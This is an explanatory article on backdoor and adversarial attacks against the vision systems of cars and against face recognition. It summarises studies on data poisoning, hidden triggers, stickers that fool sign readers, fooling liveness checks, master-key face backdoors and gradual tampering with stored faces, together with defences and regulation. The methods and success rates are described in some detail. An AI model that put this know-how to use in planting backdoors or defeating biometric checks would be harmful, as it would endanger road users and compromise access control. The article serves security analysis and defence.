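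Cars sold in the United States may not check their sign readings against a map. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling brands there. They found sign-reading cameras in 13 brands, and for 12 of those they found no evidence that the software combined the camera with another source. Carmakers don't publish their designs, so this doesn't prove that the cars lack a map check.

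Driverless cars have nobody to overrule a wrong reading, but they usually have more sources of information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says it makes detailed maps in advance that include stop signs and traffic lights. A sticker on a mapped stop sign should therefore matter less than one on a temporary sign at roadworks. Waymo hasn't publicly explained in detail what its software does when the map and camera data conflict. Tesla's driver assistance can react to signs automatically but needs a driver to supervise it.

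### A vote over five frames

Suppose a car accepts a label only if at least three of five frames agree on it. If a trigger works in each frame with probability $p$, and the frames are independent, the attack wins the vote with probability

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong frames. For $p = 0.9$ they are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, which add up to about 99%, so voting makes a reliable trigger more reliable. It makes an unreliable trigger less reliable, since the total for $p = 0.4$ is only about 32%.

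Real frames aren't independent. At 20 frames a second, a car doing 50 km/h moves less than 3 metres between the first frame and the fifth. The sun, the dirt on the lens and the angle of the sticker hardly change in that time, so if the trigger fails in one frame it will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, where a trigger works in every frame on 40% of drives and in none on the rest, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with or without the vote.

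Distance has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues printed an adversarial pattern designed to stop a network from detecting a stop sign, and measured how often it worked as the camera approached. It succeeded in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. The average was 57%, which is a poor guide to either distance. Over five consecutive frames, the attack would succeed every time at the longer distance and fail nearly every time at the shorter one.

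### Stickers that failed on four cars

Wang and colleagues also tested four production cars, all 2023 or 2024 models, with adversarial stickers rather than backdoors. They used three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector, computed the patterns on two publicly available types of network, and drove the cars past the printed patterns on the roof of a car park.

Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and the researchers tried each three times. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the same car missed a stop sign on all three attempts. The patterns' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

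One reason may be how the cars store signs. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. Because a single correct reading is enough for such a car to store a sign, a pattern that hides a sign has to work at every point on the approach, while a fake sign has to work only once.

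The example with five independent frames shows how much this matters:

| What the attack needs | 90% success per frame | 40% success per frame |
|---|---|---|
| At least three wrong frames of five | 99.1% | 31.7% |
| Five wrong frames | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| At least one wrong frame | Over 99.9% | 92.2% |

Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stretches of road instead of frames. If $f_j$ is the success rate in stretch $j$, they estimate the chance of hiding a real sign as $\prod_j f_j$ and the chance of making a fake one appear as $1-\prod_j(1-f_j)$. On this estimate, the pattern with an average success rate of 57% hides a stop sign only 6.6% of the time. The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it probably understates how often hiding succeeds.

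The tests on the car park roof were also harder for the attacker than a real road would be. The cars drove at 5 mph, the speed limit there, so they took over 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph they would have taken less than four, with far fewer chances to read the sign correctly. There were also only three attempts per combination, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time.

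*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* had already reported in 2019 that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial system on the road. A newer method, described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did much better than the ones Wang and colleagues tried. It uses an image generator to make pictures that people see as street art but a network classifies as signs. Cars from two leading brands displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. In a driving simulator, a car braked for a fake stop sign in all ten runs, while older attacks never made it stop because they worked only at close range. The tests on real cars recorded what the display showed, not whether the car slowed down.

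### What changes with a backdoor

These results apply only partly to backdoors. The stickers often failed because the researchers had designed them on networks other than the ones in the cars. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the car's own network doesn't have this problem. But getting a backdoor into a carmaker's network is much harder than printing a sticker.

The cars' memory for signs would still matter. To make a stop sign read as a speed limit, a backdoor has to hide one sign and create another. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the car keeps its first reading, which it makes when the sign is still far away. At that distance, the large letters on a stop sign may be legible while a small sticker is still a blur, so such a car should be harder to attack with a small trigger. If later readings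 replace earlier ones, the last reading decides the displayed speed limit, and the car makes that reading when the sticker is clearest.

No public test seems to have put a backdoored sign reader in a production car. Reif, Stolz and colleagues from Radboud University and the German Aerospace Centre came closer than most in *The Image Scaling Attack* by testing a detector and classifier together. They trained the classifier on poisoned pictures from the German benchmark (GTSRB).

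They hid the trigger by exploiting the step that shrinks pictures before training. Their program reduced pictures from 800×800 pixels to 64×64 by copying pixels at regular intervals, which kept only 0.6% of them. An attacker who changes only those pixels can add a yellow patch that is practically invisible in the full-size picture but appears after shrinking. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the victim uses, and other methods take more work to exploit. An inspector who looked at the shrunken pictures would see the patch.

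With 5% of the training pictures poisoned and relabelled as "100 km/h", the attack success rate was 99.0%. Clean accuracy was 97.1%, the same as without the backdoor. An unpoisoned network gave that label to 3.3% of the pictures with the trigger, about the share that really showed a 100 km/h sign. In a clean-label version with a green patch, poisoning 30% of the target class, or about 1% of the training set, produced a 93.5% success rate.

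The researchers then photographed real signs with stickers on them. They report that yellow stickers reliably set off the backdoor at different distances and angles, while pink and green ones had no effect on the same network. They don't say how many photographs they took or give a success rate, and they didn't test combining several frames, checking signs against a map, or using a vehicle. The experiment shows that a backdoor can get through detection and classification, but not how often it would get through the later steps.

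### Lanes and road surfaces

Misreading a lane or missing an obstacle can affect steering and braking more directly than misreading a speed limit. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training pictures for four lane-detection networks. They used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a small traffic cone to each one, at the spot that most affected the network's output. They then changed the labels so that the lane markings disappeared, shifted sideways or turned by 9 degrees.

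With mud as the trigger, the average success rate on a set of city and motorway scenes was 67 to 76%, depending on the network. The researchers then placed real cones on closed roads and took 100 pictures by day and night. The attack that shifts the lanes worked on 57% of them, compared with 74% in the digital test with mud. Simulating rain, blurring the pictures or partly covering them reduced the figure to 45–49%. Because these are still pictures, they don't show whether a moving car would leave its lane or correct itself a few frames later.

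Repairing the network didn't work well. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on clean pictures, the digital attack still succeeded 64% of the time. Pruning 400 of the last layer's 512 neurons cut the attack's success rate to 16%, but also lowered accuracy from 74% to 21%, which would make the lane detector useless.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel in a scene as road, car, person and so on. Their backdoors made the networks label cars as road, empty road as cars, cars as people and pavements as road. On a large set of American driving scenes, the attacks changed the labels of 91 to 98% of the intended pixels, and creating cars on an empty road worked best. The attacker can also restrict the trigger to certain objects, such as red cars, which makes accidental discovery less likely.

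Zhang and colleagues say that the backdoors largely preserve performance on clean pictures, but PSPNet, one of their networks, did worse. It scored 0.59 without a backdoor and only 0.49 to 0.51 with three of the four main attacks, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct regions. A carmaker that knew what score to expect would notice the drop. The triggers were faint shapes blended into image files, so whether they would work on a real street is unknown.

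Another sensor could help more when the camera system mistakes a car for road than when it misreads a sign. The car still reflects laser pulses from a lidar, but a lidar can't read the number on a speed limit sign.

### A backdoor for stormy weather

A carmaker may want a large, accurate network in bad weather, when the car drives slowly, and a smaller, faster one on a clear road. A "supernet" provides both by storing one set of weights and using different parts of it as separate networks. It can contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that works in one subnetwork and stays almost inactive in the others.

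Ordinary poisoning doesn't confine a backdoor to one subnetwork, because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned a supernet trained on German signs this way, the trigger worked in nearly every subnetwork. VillainNet therefore trains the target subnetwork to respond to the trigger and randomly chosen others to ignore it. It emphasises the second task more when a subnetwork is very different from the target. The attacker has to control the training and know how the car chooses between subnetworks.

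On the German signs, the attack succeeded 75 to 99.6% of the time in the target subnetwork, so the paper's summary figure of about 99% applies only to its better results. When the smallest, middle and largest subnetworks weren't the target, the attack's success rate in them was mostly below 7%, although it reached 17% in one case.

The researchers estimate that a defender would have to check 66 subnetworks on average to find one that exposes the backdoor, with a range from 15 to 250. They counted a subnetwork as exposing it if the trigger worked unusually often there. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this, so the task is harder than estimated. However, a carmaker knows which subnetworks its cars use and can test only those, which makes the task easier.

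The storm illustrates how an attacker might use VillainNet. The researchers tested the attack only on image files from GTSRB and CIFAR-10, not in a vehicle.

### How much would redundancy help?

No one appears to have publicly documented a backdoor attack on the vision system of a car in everyday use. This is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator who found that a car had misread one sign would probably suspect an ordinary error.

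The main reason to take the danger seriously is that a carmaker installs the same network in many thousands of cars, so one successful poisoning would make all of them respond to the same cheap sticker. Human drivers would see a normal sign with a bit of yellow paper on it. The attacker could also wait until the cars were on the road before using the trigger.

Errors in the steps after sign recognition can also cause crashes. *BADControl* put backdoors in the controllers that turn driving decisions into acceleration and steering. Every test of adaptive cruise control ended in a crash with the backdoor active, and none did without it. This attack doesn't involve images, but it shows why a carmaker can't rely on later steps to correct every earlier mistake.

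However, an attacker who can reach a stop sign could cover it or take it down instead of spending months getting into a supply chain. A driver who is paying attention will stop at a sign the car has misread. A driverless car may have the sign on its map, and even if it enters the junction, it can still brake for traffic it detects.

This kind of redundancy works only if the second source fails independently of the first. Two cameras running the same backdoored network will both misread the sign. A map can share the fault too, because some map makers, such as Mobileye, collect road data from cameras in customers' cars. If those cameras ran the backdoored network, a sticker that stayed on a sign long enough might put the wrong speed limit on the map.

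In a car with an attentive driver, a backdoored sign reader would most likely show the wrong symbol or fail to give a warning. The risk is greater in cars that change speed automatically after reading a sign, especially if the driver has stopped watching the road. Public information about driverless cars isn't detailed enough to establish how often their other systems would catch the mistake.

Some newer driving systems use one network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without a separate sign reader. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) made a backdoor for such systems that is triggered by the movements of nearby cars. An attacker would activate it by driving in a particular pattern, so there would be no sticker to find.

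### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, from development until the vehicles are no longer in use. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, add protections and test them. It must also watch for attacks once the vehicles are on the road and report to the authorities at least once a year.

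The manufacturer has to identify and manage risks from suppliers too, so it can't avoid responsibility by buying a finished sign reader. The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software designed to enable an attack, which plausibly covers a backdoored network.

However, the regulation sets no specific requirements for training data, such as recording where each picture came from or searching for poisoned samples, and it doesn't require manufacturers to scan a finished network for triggers. The manufacturer decides which checks the risk calls for and has to convince the approval authority that they are enough. If the authority accepted good results on ordinary sign pictures as sufficient, it would miss the backdoors described here.

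The EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk systems to be able to resist data poisoning. Most of its requirements don't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

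## Could a backdoor defeat a working face recognition system?

The attack with purple sunglasses made a network pick the wrong name from a list of 1,283 people. Most working systems compare embeddings instead of picking from a fixed list of names. A phone or a passport gate compares the person in front of the camera with one stored face, which is called verification. A police search compares one face with everyone in a database, which is called identification.

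### From a camera picture to a match

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, describe a typical system. It has three neural networks, with ordinary software between them:

1. A detector finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes.
2. Software turns and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
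3. A network called an antispoofer checks that the camera sees a live person and not a printed photograph or a screen.
4. An extractor turns the face into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers.
5. Software compares this embedding with a stored one.

The system accepts a match between a new embedding $a$ and a stored embedding $b$ if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold $\delta$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\;\ge\;\delta$$

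The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Developers train the extractor to keep pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people apart, according to *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on photo filters that confuse face recognition.

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and the threshold was 0.6. An employee's stored embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a new photograph of the same employee gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the door opens. A stranger with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36, which is below the threshold, so the door stays shut.

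### Making any two wearers match

During training, the extractor has an extra last layer with one direction for each person in the training set. The score for a name depends on the cosine between the embedding and that person's direction. After training, the developer discards this layer because the people who enrol are usually not in the training set. If a backdoor links a trigger to one name, discarding the layer removes that name, much as the American sign backdoor lost its label in the Swedish detector.

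The extractor itself still responds to the trigger. If the attacker added the trigger to many different faces and labelled them all with the same name, training has pushed their embeddings towards one direction. If this direction is (0, 0, 1), two strangers wearing the trigger might have the embeddings (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0, 0.28, 0.96), which have a similarity of 0.92. But a wearer's similarity to the employee who enrolled without the trigger is at most 0.22, so the trigger does not give the wearer access to that employee's account.

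The attack therefore starts with an insider who enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone else who wears it can then pass as the insider. The attacker gets no more access than the insider already had, but the insider can share that access with any number of people.

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for systems that choose from a fixed list of people did poorly on systems that compare embeddings. They got a backdoor to work with a new training loss, but using it requires control of the training. Le Roux and colleagues then succeeded with poisoned pictures alone. The number of people in the training data may explain the difference. Voth and colleagues tested the fixed-list attacks on networks trained on 5 to 100 people, and those networks were also bad at recognising ordinary faces. Le Roux and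 colleagues used a dataset with thousands of people.

When 5% of the training pictures were poisoned and relabelled, all five extractor designs matched nearly every pair of people wearing the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues tried progressively lower poisoning rates on one design. The attack worked at least 99.5% of the time at 0.05%, but at most 4.2% at 0.01%. They suggest that the network forgets the trigger if it trains on too many batches in a row without a poisoned picture. Each batch had 1,024 pictures, so a poisoned one appeared in about every second batch at 0.05% and every tenth at 0.01%.

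### Through the whole system

A trigger that fools the extractor must also get past the detector and the antispoofer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses in Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Bourbao and colleagues (2024) named outsourced training and hosting as the main opportunity for attackers. Most earlier experiments had tested one network at a time, but the 2025 study combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 systems, each with a backdoor in only one network.

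Two of the attacks target the detector. One makes it report a face where there is only a printed pattern. The other makes it place the landmarks as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees, so the software tilts an upright face when it tries to straighten it. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), by most of the same researchers, introduced the landmark attack.

The researchers pasted the triggers into pictures from a set with 256 people. Their "survival rate" multiplies the share of faces detected, the share accepted as live and the share of pairs of different people that match when both have the trigger. These are results for one of the 20 systems, in per cent:

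| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (tilted landmarks) | Stripes | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Detector (tilted landmarks) | Small square | 99.6 | 35.2 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Detector (false face) | Stripes | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Antispoofer | Stripes | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
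| Antispoofer | Small square | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Extractor | Stripes | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Extractor | Small square | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

The antispoofer turned out to be a useful obstacle even though nobody had designed it to detect triggers. It apparently accepted about 96% of ordinary live faces but only 20.5% of those with the square. (The paper labels the 96% a false rejection rate, but a system that turned away nearly all its users would be useless.)

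Much of the stripes' success probably comes from disguising people so thoroughly that even a clean extractor can't tell them apart, rather than from a backdoor. When only the antispoofer had a backdoor, the clean extractor still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with stripes over their faces. Planting a backdoor in the extractor raised this only to 95.3%. The square is better evidence that a backdoor works, because the match rate was 2.9% with a clean extractor and 97.8% with a backdoored one, although the two squares differed in size.

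The survival rate also includes only one pass through the detector and antispoofer, although both the insider and the attacker must get past them. If each had a single try, the success rate for the square on the extractor would fall from 19.8% to about 4%. The rate would rise again if the insider could keep trying until enrolment worked.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoor is enough to hijack a whole system. Their results support this for some triggers, but the most successful trigger is a pattern of stripes over the entire face, which would be hard to wear without a guard noticing.

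### A sticky note on two different days

For a test with a real object, the researchers photographed a beige sticky note 20 times and used the pictures to plant a backdoor in an extractor. The attack always worked when the note was pasted in digitally. They then photographed ten people holding a real note, nine times over two days, and ran these new pictures through a complete system.

The survival rate was about 70% for pictures from the same day and about 20% for pictures from different days, probably because the light changed. The lower figure applies to most attacks, since people seldom enrol and break in on the same day. Covering two sides of the note with a hand, or drawing on it, could also stop it from working.

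Printed patterns that the detector mistook for a face did better, with a survival rate above 95%. In that attack the system compares the pattern with an enrolled copy of itself, so the sheet of paper works like a pass card. Staff supervising enrolment would presumably question anyone who held up the sheet.

### Two defences for extractors

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network trained from scratch learns to recognise the poisoned identity faster than it learns to recognise real people. Their defence removes the ten identities that the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches. This eliminated the backdoor in all five extractor designs and removed only a few honest identities out of thousands. They didn't test it on an attacker who spreads the poison over more than ten identities, and it can't help somebody who buys a finished extractor.

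A buyer could instead run two extractors from different suppliers and check whether they agree, as *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) proposes. Because the numbers in the two extractors' embeddings mean different things, another network translates between them. The check works only if at least one extractor is clean, and it adds computation for every face.

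### Getting a photograph past the liveness check

A backdoor in the antispoofer could remove the need for an insider. The attacker would hold up a photograph of an ordinary user with the trigger on it. The antispoofer would accept the photograph as a live person, and the unmodified extractor would recognise the user's face.

Le Roux and colleagues backdoored antispoofers by poisoning 10% of the training data. When tested alone, the antispoofers accepted 99.9 to 100% of photographs and screens that carried the trigger. The tests of whole systems measured matches between different people with the trigger, not between a user's photograph and the same user's stored face, so they don't show how well the rest of this attack would work. Le Roux and colleagues also used simple antispoofers, which they name as one of the study's main limitations.

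In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) made the poisoned pictures much harder to spot. They chose one picture of a face on a screen as the trigger and used a neural network to hide its features in photographs of live people. The altered photographs look almost unchanged and keep their correct label, "live". The antispoofer learns to associate the hidden features with live people, so it accepts the chosen screen picture as live.

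| Dataset | Antispoofer | Live pictures replaced (%) | Attack success (%) | Ordinary error before (%) | Ordinary error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW | STDN | 50 | 100 | 12.7 | 19.1 |
| SiW | PatchNet | 60 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| OULU-NPU | PatchNet | 80 | 43.3 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The attacker has to replace at least half of the live pictures, so this attack suits somebody who supplies the whole dataset. An outsider who can slip in only a few images could not carry it out. The paper says that the ordinary error hardly changed in the first case, but its table shows that it rose by half. Each dataset had only one trigger picture, so it is unclear whether the attack would work as well with a photograph of any chosen victim.

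### One face that matches everyone

The most powerful backdoor would let one person pass as any user. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, built one that responds to the attacker's own face, so the attacker doesn't need to wear anything special or have an insider's help. Their network takes two pictures and outputs the probability that they show the same person. The attacker, who controls the training, replaces one picture in some of the training pairs with their own face and labels those pairs "same person". Guo, Tondi and Barni report a high success rate on people who were not in the training data, with only 1% of the pairs poisoned.

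Le Roux and colleagues tried to get the same effect from a trigger in systems that compare embeddings by cosine, but never exceeded 15.2%. The likely reason is geometric. If the stored embeddings are at right angles to one another, the squares of one face's similarities to them can't add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 0.6, each match adds at least 0.36 to that sum, so the face can match at most two people. Guo and colleagues' network doesn't have this limit because its last layers learn how to compare the faces, and can learn to report a match whenever one of them is the attacker's.

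### Tampering with the stored face

An attacker can also interfere with enrolment instead of training. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that poisoning the training data is far from feasible in practice, because attackers seldom know which system they are attacking. Its attack, FIBA, uses a mask with a pattern that makes an extractor with no backdoor give all wearers similar embeddings. When Le Roux and colleagues tested the mask, 97.1% of pairs of wearers matched and the survival rate was 23.6%, slightly better than the small square achieved with a backdoored extractor. An attacker with a willing insider may therefore have little reason to plant a backdoor, though the mask is bigger and more conspicuous than the square.

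*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes an attack that relies on an unsuspecting user instead of a willing insider. The attacker installs flickering LED lamps where people enrol, and the lamps put coloured stripes into the stored pictures. The attacker later stands under similar light to pass as one of the people enrolled there.

Some systems keep updating the stored face after enrolment, so that they still recognise a user who ages or grows a beard. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic exploited this in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019). Their attacker presents a series of altered faces, each close enough for the system to accept and a little more like the attacker than the last.

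Suppose the system stores the average of the embeddings it has accepted. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, and the attacker's face is 80 degrees from the user's. The system accepts an altered face 50 degrees from the user's, which moves the average to 25 degrees. It then accepts a second one at 75 degrees, which moves the average to about 42. The attacker's real face is now 38 degrees from the average and matches it. The user's face still matches too, at 42 degrees, so the user notices nothing.

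The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases, with fewer than ten altered faces, when the attacker knew the network that extracts facial features. It succeeded in about 15% when the attacker had to prepare the faces on a different network. The attack's updates all move the stored face in one direction, and a detector based on this pattern caught over 99% of attacks after two altered faces. However, the detector sometimes mistakes natural changes in a user's appearance for an attack.

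### Phones, doors, borders and police searches

Phone owners enrol themselves, so a backdoor that needs an insider would not work against them. A backdoored liveness check would be more serious, because a thief with the phone and a photograph of its owner could get in. People also use face recognition on phones to make payments and open private files (*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, 2026). The same network may be on millions of phones, but a thief would have to get hold of each one to use the backdoor.

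The insider attack is best suited to building access, where an employee enrols with the trigger and accomplices later enter under that employee's name. But a sticky note or a patterned mask is likely to attract attention if a guard watches the door or takes the enrolment photograph.

At a border gate, the stored face comes from a passport, which is hard to forge, and officers can ask travellers to remove glasses. The backdoor by Zehavi and colleagues that makes two people match requires neither a forged passport nor glasses, because the trigger is their ordinary faces. One of them could travel on the other's passport. An officer who looked at the photograph would notice if the two people looked very different, but might not notice the swap if they looked alike.

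An attacker might want to avoid being found in a police search. Zehavi and colleagues used the same kind of weight editing to stop a network from recognising a chosen person. For ten celebrities, the edited network failed to match two pictures of the same person 97.0 to 98.3% of the time, while accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05%. But if each comparison fails 98% of the time and the failures are independent, there is still about a one in three chance of at least one match in 20 camera sightings.

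Human review helps much less here than at a border, because an officer can reject a false match but never sees a true match that the system didn't return.

Le Roux, Guo, Iwamatsu, Zehavi and their colleagues all tested networks they had trained or altered themselves, and none attacked a system in use.

### What tests and the law cover

Standard accuracy tests would probably miss these backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues followed NIST guidelines, comparing how often a system rejects the right person with how often it accepts the wrong one. Nearly all the backdoored extractors scored about the same as clean ones. The antispoofers' ordinary error rates overlapped, at 2.0 to 5.5% with a backdoor and 2.8 to 4.5% without.

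Some systems also check picture quality against international standards for passport-style photographs. Most of the triggers appeared to pass a preliminary test of this kind. The paper's figures for a system with this check are hard to interpret, because the survival rate for the small square rose from 19.8% to 51.3%, and adding a filter can't let more faces through.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further than an accuracy test by requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The mention of pretrained components matters for a company that buys its feature extractor. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular scan or a maximum attack success rate.

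These duties cover remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in street camera footage. They generally don't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as phone unlocking and most face checks at doors and in payments. The Act's list of high-risk border uses also excludes verifying travel documents. The rule on poisoning would therefore apply to a backdoored police search but might not apply to a backdoored passport gate.

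For remote identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the high-risk duties to these uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
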